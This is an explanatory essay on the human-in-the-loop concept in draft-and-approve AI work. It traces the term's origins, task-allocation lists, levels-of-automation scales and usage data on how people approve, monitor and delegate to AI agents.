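# Can a clear line be drawn between human and machine roles when AI drafts and a human approves?

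## What a human in the loop does when AI writes the draft

Generative AI produces new text, code, images or plans, rather than a score or a category. Many organisations now use a draft-and-approve arrangement, in which the AI writes the first version of a letter, report, analysis or computer program and a person approves its release. That person is the approver. Review means examining the substance of the draft, and an approver can release a draft without doing it.

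An approver is one kind of "human in the loop", which in its plainest sense means a person who must act before a particular machine output takes effect. Johann Laux, who studies AI oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, said on its podcast *The Human Interface* in 2026 that people tend to trust an AI system more once they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human oversees the system badly. So it matters whether the phrase marks a real line between the machine's role and the person's. People disagree about that, partly because engineers, soldiers and computer scientists have used the phrase for different jobs.

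### Where the phrase comes from

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a feedback loop. A control system compares the state of a machine with the state its operators want, acts to reduce the difference, and measures again. A thermostat does all of this alone. In a hand-flown aircraft the pilot does part of it, so engineers who wanted to predict the aircraft's behaviour had to include the pilot in their models. The field held its *Second Annual NASA-University Conference on Manual Control* in February 1966 (NASA, 1966). Engineers of that period spoke of a "man in the loop". In what they called a compensatory system, the operator sees the gap between the commanded state and the actual one and works to close it. Human-in-the-loop simulation kept this sense, because what a person does in a flight simulator, or in a trial where air traffic controllers direct simulated planes, changes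 what happens next. The person in these loops continuously supplies part of the control rather than approving anything.

Military planners came to use "in the loop" for deciding rather than steering. In its *UAS Flight Plan* for unmanned aircraft (2009), the US Air Force meant the "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It expected that by 2047 technology could cut this cycle to millionths or billionths of a second, too fast for a person to make each decision. The planners foresaw people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions and keep the power to override.

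The definitions most people now borrow came from the campaign against autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop acts without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. It cited a US system for shooting down incoming rockets and mortar shells, whose operator has about half a second to overrule it. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive also treated a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" as a kind of autonomous weapon, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

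In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that "in the loop" originally required a human who could halt the system, and that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further away from it. Their model of a human in the loop is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had thirty minutes to assess a warning of nuclear attack and judged it to be a malfunction.

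Machine learning added another meaning, in which the human in the loop labels data, corrects outputs or rates answers, and developers train the model on the results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that all these roles now fall to the ordinary user of an AI agent, a generative AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. The user has a duty to prevent unintended harm, which comes from aviation, and a duty to authorise consequential actions, which comes from weapons. Developers may also train models on the user's clicks.

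When AI drafts letters and none leaves until an official signs it, the official is in the loop. If letters go out automatically while a supervisor watches and can stop them, the supervisor is on the loop. If nobody watches, people are out of the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. It describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

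Laux considers a chatbot's user to be in the loop, because the text has no effect until someone uses it. If an agent acts on its own recommendations, Laux considers its user to be on the loop. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) called a human in the loop the current default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

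Researchers on automation also use "out of the loop" for an operator who is still at the controls but has lost track of what the system is doing. Mitchell and colleagues apply this sense to people who supervise agents. An approver can therefore be in the loop by procedure but unaware of what the AI is doing.

### A definition that its own authors call misleading

*Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), defines a human in the loop as someone "involved in a single, particular decision" made together with an algorithm. Anyone who can change an individual decision, approve it or immediately implement it qualifies, including some people whom others would describe as "on the loop". The definition also includes people who achieve nothing, whereas other scholars hold that a human who merely rubber-stamps an output is not in the loop. Crootof and colleagues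 chose this broad definition because they wanted to study the law as it is, and the law regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure that they can do what lawmakers want.

They call this definition misleading because it directs attention to one person at one moment, while people shape the system long before that moment and continue to shape it afterwards. People design the system, select the training data and pose the question that the system answers. Later, people carry out the conclusion and evaluate how the decisions went.

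Where the boundary of the loop lies is a choice. For example, if a lift's task is to move the car up and down on request, no human is in the loop, since lift operators have gone. If the task for the same lift includes choosing the floor and calling the lift, the passenger does most of the deciding and the machine only carries it out. Policy involves the same choice. When the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that rules on autonomous weapons should concern selecting and attacking targets, it left the people who build and train systems that recommend targets to soldiers outside the loop.

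If "the human in the loop" means only the person who signs an AI draft, it leaves out the people who chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and decided which documents it would receive. Each of them may have shaped the draft more than the person who signs it.

### From one output to many hidden choices

A credit score gives the person one output to accept or reject. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) write about policing, which has long used similarly narrow tools. They argue that a bounded output makes it straightforward "to specify where automated judgement ends and human responsibility begins". The machine's contribution is clear, and an auditor can measure how often the machine was wrong.

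That clarity never guaranteed independent judgement. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). But an outsider could at least compare the tool's rating with the officer's decision.

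With a draft there is much less to put side by side. An invented case, simple enough to vary, shows why:

A benefits officer receives an application. A model summarises the file, recommends refusal and writes the letter. The officer reads for ninety seconds, changes two words and signs.

The recommendation is the only part that looks like a score. The rest of the text also contains choices, but nothing on the page marks them. If the applicant's bank statements and declared income disagree, the summary may give only one figure. It may open with a missed deadline and mention the applicant's illness only in the last line, or leave out a doctor's note altogether. The letter may tell the applicant that she "failed to provide" a document or that the office "has not yet received" it, and the second wording makes it clearer that she can still send it. Every sentence could be accurate, but as Relins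 and Birks put it, "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead".

Checking such a text is different from checking a number because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, long-form text often has no single correct answer to compare it with. Omissions are even harder to catch. The officer can discover that a doctor's note is missing from the summary only by reading the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. We can tell from the two changed words that the officer read some of the letter, but not whether anyone checked the file.

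Nevada uses something close to this for appeals over unemployment benefits, a tool the state began working on with Google in September 2023. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the AI compares the transcript of a video hearing with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision to an official called an appeals referee, who verifies the findings and the legal provisions. Officials told Gizmodo in 2024 that writing a determination would take five minutes in some cases, down from several hours. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent said the tool cost $2.6 million and objected that claimants cannot opt out.

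In its own account, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, the state calls its philosophy "resolutely human-centered" and says it expects referees to spend the time they save on analysis and legal interpretation. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned in The Nevada Independent that reviewers could trust the AI's decision too much. The five-minute figure is compatible with both views, because a referee who no longer has to type for hours might think harder about the case or simply move on to the next one.

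### Three questions in one phrase

To say that the benefits officer was "in the loop" is to give one answer to three questions.

1. Who did the work?
2. Whose judgement settled the matter?
3. Who answers for it?

In the invented case, the model did almost all of the reading and writing. Because the officer signed the refusal, the officer and the department are the obvious ones to answer for it. It is harder to tell whether the officer exercised any judgement, because the finished letter would look the same either way. The officer may know this type of claim well and have seen within a minute that it had to fail, or may have been just as ready to sign an approval.

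Before AI, the same clerk could read the file, weigh it and sign the letter, so there was little reason to separate doing the work, exercising judgement and answering for the result. Open-source software projects now separate these roles explicitly. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 88 of 118 such projects' policies on AI-generated code, or 74%, require a human in the loop. The policy of Selenium, a tool for testing websites, states "You are the author" and requires contributors to read, review and understand all AI-assisted output before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor answers for the code even though a machine may have written it, and the duty to understand it is meant to ensure that a person exercises judgement before submitting it.

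A person can also be made responsible without having had a chance to judge. Crootof and colleagues report sixteen known instances in which Tesla's software switched off the autopilot less than one second before an impact, returning control to the driver. Each driver was then formally in charge of a crash that nobody could have prevented in the time left. Someone approving a queue of AI drafts has more time than that, but how much depends on their employer.

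### Three views of the line

On one view the line is clear, because the human has the final say. A draft doesn't affect anyone's benefits until the officer adopts it, and the officer is free to rewrite it, reverse it or throw it away. Official descriptions of AI tools often rely on this view. In Nevada, Fortune (2024) reported, a human being "will make the final decision", with the AI's suggestion as part of the process. On this view, the officer may do poor work in those ninety seconds, but the work is still the officer's, just as it would be if a junior colleague had written the letter.

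Others hold that the difference between the human's role and the machine's is only a matter of degree. The EDPS argues that a system's suggestions frame the options a person sees, which "blurs the boundary" between the two roles and makes the decision depend on both. An officer might read the whole file and rewrite the letter, sign it unread, or do anything in between, and no particular number of minutes or changed words turns the machine's decision into the officer's. People who hold this view would ask how much the officer contributed, and would expect the answer to vary from letter to letter.

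The remaining view is that an organisation must set rules beforehand for who does what and who answers for it, because neither the letter nor the signature shows who weighed the evidence. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) takes this approach. It covers whether an institution has documented the roles and responsibilities in its oversight, and whether the job description of the person who supervises the system explicitly mentions the power to override it. Selenium's rule "You are the author" similarly makes the contributor the author for the project's purposes, however the code was written.

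## Dividing the work by task

The oldest way for an organisation to set roles by rule is to divide the work by task. Engineers call this function allocation. They list every task in a job and assign each one to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. For AI drafts, the model might do the reading and writing while the official who signs makes the decision.

### Fitts's list

The psychologist Paul Fitts drew up the best-known list in 1951 for a report on air traffic control. He credited people with six abilities: noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. He credited machines with five: reacting fast and applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating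 and deducing, and doing many things at once.

Fitts compared people with the "present-day machines" of his time, a phrase quoted in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*. Machines overtook people decades ago in at least one ability he listed as a human strength, long-term memory for large amounts of information. The method stayed in use even as its entries became outdated. Engineers nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and Crootof and colleagues cite a US Defense Department handbook that still used a version in 1987. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2014) attribute its survival despite heavy criticism to virtues that philosophers look for in a scientific theory, such as plausibility and ease of interpretation.

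Drafting is hard to place on Fitts's list, which gave routine work to machines and judgement to people. Summarising a benefits file requires both, so an office that assigns summarising to the model and judging to the official has also given the model some of the judging.

### What happens to the work that remains

A list of this kind rests on the assumption that a machine can take over one task and leave the others unchanged. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject that assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, arguing that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so counting who does which task misses its real effects. An official who writes her own refusal letters gets to know each file by writing about it. Once a model writes them, she has to get to know the file in some other way or check a letter about a file she has never read. That checking is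 a new task, which a list drawn up before the model took over the writing would not include.

Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. Designers typically leave the operator in charge of abnormal conditions, so the operator has to handle the hardest situations with less practice at running the process normally.

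Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seen human work change in this way among its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Instead they build tools that make the agents' work visible and use them to monitor the agents, which the company calls "meta-work". Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. These are customers describing a product they chose to buy, but their accounts are close to what Dekker and Woods expected.

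Dekker and Woods would replace the question "who does what?" with the question of how to make people and machines get along together. That is probably the better question for someone designing a workplace. But a benefits office still has to decide whether the model should write refusals at all, and it is hard to decide that without some comparison of human and machine abilities.

### The MABA-MABA trap

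Lawmakers often reason from the same list. Algorithms handle unusual cases and contested norms badly and people handle them better, so lawmakers add a person. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap". The mistake is to treat the pair as the sum of its parts and overlook how the two perform together. Ideally, the machine settles easy cases quickly and the person takes time over the hard ones. But the person may instead slow the machine down and bring back the inconsistency it would have removed, while the machine's pace leaves the person too little time to consider context. Crootof and colleagues also point out that human oversight is circular here, because people have to monitor a system meant to improve on people.

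Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose an official judges 80 of 100 claims correctly, a model judges 90 correctly, and the official using the model judges 85 correctly. The official does better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone, so whether the office gains from combining them depends on which of the two it would otherwise have used.

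Human-AI combinations performed worse when the task was to make a decision and significantly better when it was to create something. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the average gain there was too uncertain to rule out zero. Combinations also tended to gain where people outperformed the AI and to lose where the AI outperformed people. In draft-and-approve work, writing the letter is a creative task, but approving it looks more like the decisions where combinations lost. The studies date from January 2020 to June 2023, though, and many tested systems that offered a prediction or a category rather than a text.

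### The jagged frontier

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported an early large experiment on generative AI in professional work. They called the limit of the model's ability a "jagged frontier" because the model can do some tasks well but fail at others that seem equally hard to a person.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. Some consultants developed and marketed a new product, a creative task in 18 parts that was within GPT-4's ability. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without it.

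The other consultants received a business case that the experimenters had designed to defeat GPT-4. It required them to combine figures from a spreadsheet with what people had said in interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 60% and about 71% in the two groups with GPT-4. The experimenters assigned the AI at random, so some of those who failed with it would presumably have succeeded alone. An approver who can do a task alone may therefore still get it wrong with AI. Because the case was designed to be hard for GPT-4, the drop is weak evidence of how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work.

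By the time Dell'Acqua and colleagues published the journal version in March 2026, two and a half years after the working paper, GPT-4 was several generations old. Combining a spreadsheet with interview notes is now ordinary work for an AI agent. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) describes models that operate by themselves for hours. Users now give Claude the most discretion when it makes things like apps, games and presentations, which require choosing among many possibilities. Anthropic notes that work requiring such sustained judgement has historically been hard to automate.

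### Three ways to do the same task

Consultants in the 2023 experiment also differed in how they shared the work with the AI. Some, whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues called centaurs, gave some parts to the AI and did the others themselves. Those they called cyborgs worked with the AI continuously, so that the two contributions were mixed together.

Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied these habits more closely in a later working paper. They examined more than 200 consultants who completed the same strategic task, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The paper added a third group, the self-automators, who handed the AI the whole job and engaged little with its output. AllMind's digest of the findings, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, reports that 60% of the 244 consultants were cyborgs, 14% were centaurs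 and 27% were self-automators.

Centaurs were the most accurate, which Fortune (2026) attributes to their keeping control of the analysis and using their own judgement on the AI's output. Centaurs and cyborgs both wrote more persuasive recommendations than self-automators, who were the fastest but improved neither their knowledge of the field nor their skill with AI. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work, and its confident justifications persuaded them to accept wrong answers.

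These results are a problem for measuring the human share by effort, because the cyborgs put in plenty of effort and were still less accurate than the centaurs. They are also a problem for drawing the line by task, because the consultants all had the same task and divided it in three different ways. A job description that read "strategic analysis: human, with AI support" would have covered all three. The consultants also chose their own way of working, so the centaurs' better results may partly reflect the kind of people who chose that approach.

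### Sorting conversations into automation and augmentation

Anthropic's usage data give some idea of how people share tasks with AI outside experiments. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched a million Claude conversations to tasks in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Within a single job, they found AI use for some tasks but not others. Among physical therapists' tasks, for example, they found it in research and patient education but not in hands-on treatment.

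They then had Claude sort conversations into five patterns. They grouped these under two terms from economics, automation (technology substitutes for human labour) and augmentation (technology complements what people can do).

| Pattern | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a complete task with little further exchange | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Reports results back, such as error messages, until the task is done | Automation |
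| Task iteration | Refines a piece of work with Claude over several turns | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Brings their own work for Claude to check or improve | Augmentation |

In the data from December 2024 and January 2025, 57% of conversations counted as augmentation and 43% as automation. The classifier used only the transcript, which showed what the user asked for, whether they followed up, and what they provided.

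The patterns are hard to tell apart. Handa and colleagues give one example of task iteration in which a user calls a draft marketing strategy a good start and asks for concrete metrics. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic illustrates the feedback loop with a user who has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. In both cases a person reads a draft and requests a change, yet task iteration counts as augmentation and the feedback loop counts as automation.

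The share of use counted as augmentation depends heavily on how feedback loops are classified. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) draws on the same series of data but counts feedback loops as augmentation, and arrives at 78.7% augmentation. Feedback loops make up 32.5 points of that. Classifying them as automation, as Anthropic does, lowers the augmentation share to 46.2% for the same user behavior.

Labeling whole tasks loses even more detail. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels each O\*NET task "automation" or "augmentation", depending on which accounts for more of the conversations about it. It labels one task "augmentation" on a split of 48.2% to 47.9%. It labels preparing and grading tests "automation", although 36% of the conversations about that task were augmentative.

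The transcript also leaves out what the user does after the chat, which matters most to an approver. Handa and colleagues say they could not see whether users checked a reply against other sources, pasted it into a document or only took ideas from it. They suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher, since people may edit the text after leaving the chat. If the benefits officer asks for a refusal letter in one message and then spends an hour comparing it with the file, her conversation is directive and counts as automation. The measured share of augmentation could also be too high, because if she asks for five changes of tone and never opens the file, the conversation probably counts as augmentation.

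For this reason, "augmentation" is a poor measure of human review. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* puts augmentation at 52% and automation at 45% for November 2025, and describes the 52% as users who reviewed outputs and made final decisions. The data can't show that, because the 52% also includes users such as a student who asks Claude to explain neural networks and has no draft to approve.

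The evidence is clearer on how much the product matters. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 types of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code, its tool for programming and other agentic work, than in Claude's chat and its office agent, Cowork. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of exchange, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The gap was smaller but remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used Sonnet, one of its model families. The same task, such as writing a blog post, can therefore fall on either side of the line depending on the product used.

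### Asking workers where the line should go

Usage data describe what people do with AI, while Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked workers what they would want from it. Their Human Agency Scale ranks tasks by how much a person has to contribute, whereas the usual automation scales focus on the machine. At H1 the AI agent does the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input to do its best. At H3 the person and the agent are equal partners and outperform either alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

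Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated what was technically feasible. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often wanted level H3. Workers and experts agreed on the level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter.

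Ratings for text-based jobs can differ widely. Editors were the only occupation whose workers mostly chose H5, while experts rated the work of proofreaders, computer programmers and travel agents as mostly H1. The experts also differed among themselves. Their agreement on the scale was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The popularity of H3 calls for caution. Shao and colleagues treat the workers' ratings as desires, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is closer to a forecast. The definition of H3 also includes the claim that an equal partnership outperforms both partners working alone. Experiments have to test that, whatever workers want, and in the pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues the average combination did not outperform both. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) adds that preference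 studies mainly cover what workers want AI to do, not what happens once an employer has installed it and decided who has authority over it.

### How long a line by task lasts

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings reflect the AI of early 2025 and will need repeating. Usage also changes quickly. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the total in eight months. But augmentation was back above half by November 2025 and reached 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

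Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of the index that coding kept moving from the chat product to the API, which lets software send requests to Claude directly. Automation was more common on the API, where Anthropic had put it at 77% of business uses in September 2025, but the March edition also reports a sharp fall in automation there. The figure for chat can therefore stay steady while the way people work changes considerably.

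Of about 9,700 Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their usage for the June report, nearly six in ten expected AI to handle a larger share of their work tasks within a year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about the situation at hand. These users still assign judgement to humans, as Fitts did 75 years ago, even though Claude now makes more of the choices in their own apps and presentations.

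A division based on ability therefore has to specify a date and a model, and someone has to test it again whenever the model changes, with the official and the model working together as well as separately. A division based on something else can last longer. The benefits office could keep reserving refusals for an official after the model became better than the official at reading files, but it would need a reason other than the official's skill.

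## Dividing the work by level of automation

An office that reserves refusals for an official still has to decide how much of the work the model may do before the official takes over. The model could fetch documents, list possible outcomes, or prepare a finished refusal that needs only a signature. Engineers call these differences levels of automation, which range from work a person does unaided to work a machine does unsupervised.

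### The ten-level scale

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of undersea vehicles that people operated from a distance. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Their table ran to three pages. Most people know it in the shorter wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000):

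| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance, so the human takes all decisions and actions |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Executes that suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution |
| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human |
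| 8 | Informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human |

Draft-and-approve is level 5. If the benefits officer had to type the recommended refusal into another system and send it herself, the arrangement would be level 4. If letters went out every Friday unless she objected, it would be level 6.

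An officer might spend ninety seconds on each letter at either level 5 or level 6, but when she is off sick, the letters wait at level 5 and go out at level 6. This is good evidence that the line is clear, because anyone can find out which arrangement an office has by asking what happens when nobody responds.

### Four stages instead of one

The level says nothing about how the computer arrived at its suggestion. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore applied levels separately to four stages of a job: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. In the benefits case the work divides like this:

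| Stage | The model | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Reads the file and picks out what goes into the summary | Nothing, unless she opens the file |
| Analysing | Compares the applicant's circumstances with the rules | Nothing, unless she repeats the comparison |
| Choosing | Recommends refusal | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Acting | Writes the letter | Changes two words and signs, which releases it |

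The model does almost all of the gathering and analysis, and the officer controls only the last step. She can stop any letter, but what she knows about the applicant comes from those first two stages, in which she took no part.

Suppose the office removes the recommendation, so that the model only supplies a summary and the officer chooses the outcome. On the single scale, this is a large move towards human control. But if the summary leaves out the doctor's note, she will probably still refuse the claim, and the refusal will now look like entirely her decision.

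Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They were more wary of automating decisions, where errors can have serious consequences, than of using a reliable system to gather and analyse information. That advice is harder to follow with generative AI, which often gathers information, analyses it and writes a draft in a single step.

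### Scales for AI agents

Newer scales deal with AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. Its running example is a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. As an operator, the user plans the research and does the browsing, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request.
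2. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan with the agent, divides the tasks and can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and findings but cannot edit them directly.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

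At level 3 the agent might ask what kind of report the user wants, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks for confirmation. Feng and colleagues hold the model and its tools constant because they regard autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from the agent's ability. Developers could therefore require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

People approve things at both ends of this scale. A level 1 agent may propose an action but cannot carry it out until the user agrees, and a level 4 agent needs agreement for consequential actions. A benefits officer who opens each file and asks the model for a summary and then a letter is an operator. She would be an approver if she worked through a queue of finished letters, though her signature would look the same.

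*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale of AI use in mathematics and machine learning research. At level 0 the researcher uses no AI. At level 1 the AI is a consultant that answers questions. At level 2 it is a typist, and the researcher accepts, edits or rejects each output. At level 3 it is a collaborator that writes and runs code for one task at a time, and the researcher reviews the result and assigns the next task.

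At level 4, the highest, the AI is a "research associate". The researcher approves a plan, and the agent then runs experiments, records results and revises the plan for hours or days, with occasional correction. The longest session by Zimmer and colleagues lasted more than 20 hours. The researcher "steers" and "audits", but still has to check the results rigorously, confirm that they are original and decide what deserves publication. Even at this level, the human does a substantial share of the work, much of it at the end.

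Level numbers from one scale mean little on another. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) puts an agent that drafts medical reports for a clinician to confirm at the lowest of three levels, but Sheridan and Verplank's scale would put it in the middle. Level names are just as unreliable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales and shows that "consultant" and "collaborator" refer to the AI in one scale and to the user in another. If a manager tells staff that the office uses "AI at the consultant level", this could mean that the AI gives advice or that it does the work and asks the user for advice.

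Several newer scales are meant to fix particular weaknesses. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels and matches them to ranges on the old ten-level scale. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an organisation allows an agent to do, regardless of what the agent can do. Its informal names for the human role run from "hands on" through "instructions on", "eyes on" and "mind on" to "mind off". *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets a level for each skill separately, so a benefits office could let a model send appointment reminders by itself but hold its refusals for human approval. An agent moves up a level only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, but the system moves it down automatically when quality drops.

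### One session, several levels

All of these scales are hard to apply to an ordinary hour of work. A programmer at the benefits office might use an agent to change the software that produces the letters. She and the agent draft a plan, and she strikes out one step. The agent asks which of two date formats she prefers. It then edits files for twenty minutes while she answers email, until she notices it changing the wrong template and stops it. She corrects one line herself, lets the agent finish, and reads the result before accepting it.

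In Feng and colleagues' terms, she has been a collaborator, a consultant, something close to an observer, an operator and an approver, all with the same product and settings. A developer can still assign the agent a level based on its design, but that level would describe only part of the hour.

Studies of real use also find people moving between roles. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits beforehand, planning together, watching the agent run, and reviewing its output. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to about ten agent actions.

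Anthropic also had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic calls this a clear division of labour, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. The tendency is clear, but the boundary is not, since Claude made about 30% of the decisions about what to do. The count also weights every decision equally, so a user who made only one decision about how to do the work may have made the one that mattered.

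People's habits change with experience too. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. It concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomous an agent is in practice.

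### Approving the action, the plan or the result

The level of automation also depends on what the person approves. An agent may ask before each action, ask once about its plan, or present only the finished result. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% said they checked the result once the agent had finished, and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step.

Approving each action gives a person the finest control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how the software company LangChain lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call an agent makes. It also reports signs of strain in this kind of oversight because an agent can take so many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests for single actions but rejected 39% of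 plans.

The gap suggests that people engage more with plans, which contain choices worth arguing about, than with single commands, most of which are routine. A rejection may also just be a request for another version. HULA is a coding system in which engineers must approve a list of planned file changes. They approved 82% of plans, according to *Waypoint* (2026), which cautions that approval does not establish how carefully anyone reviewed a plan. *Waypoint* also describes developers who assumed the agent had followed the plan and so spent less effort reviewing the code.

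That assumption is risky because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. The benefits officer could approve a plan that includes "check the medical evidence" and never learn that the model overlooked the doctor's note. If she approved each action, she might notice that the model never opened the note, but only if she already knew the note existed. The finished letter would give her no sign of the note either.

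In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. On the ten-level scale, commands have moved from level 5 to level 7 or higher. The finished change remains at level 5 if the programmer still reads the code before it goes into use, so a single session can involve two levels of automation.

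Organisations can also set approval by type of action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that lets agents edit files in a user's project without asking. The agents must always ask before submitting a job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter their own permissions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

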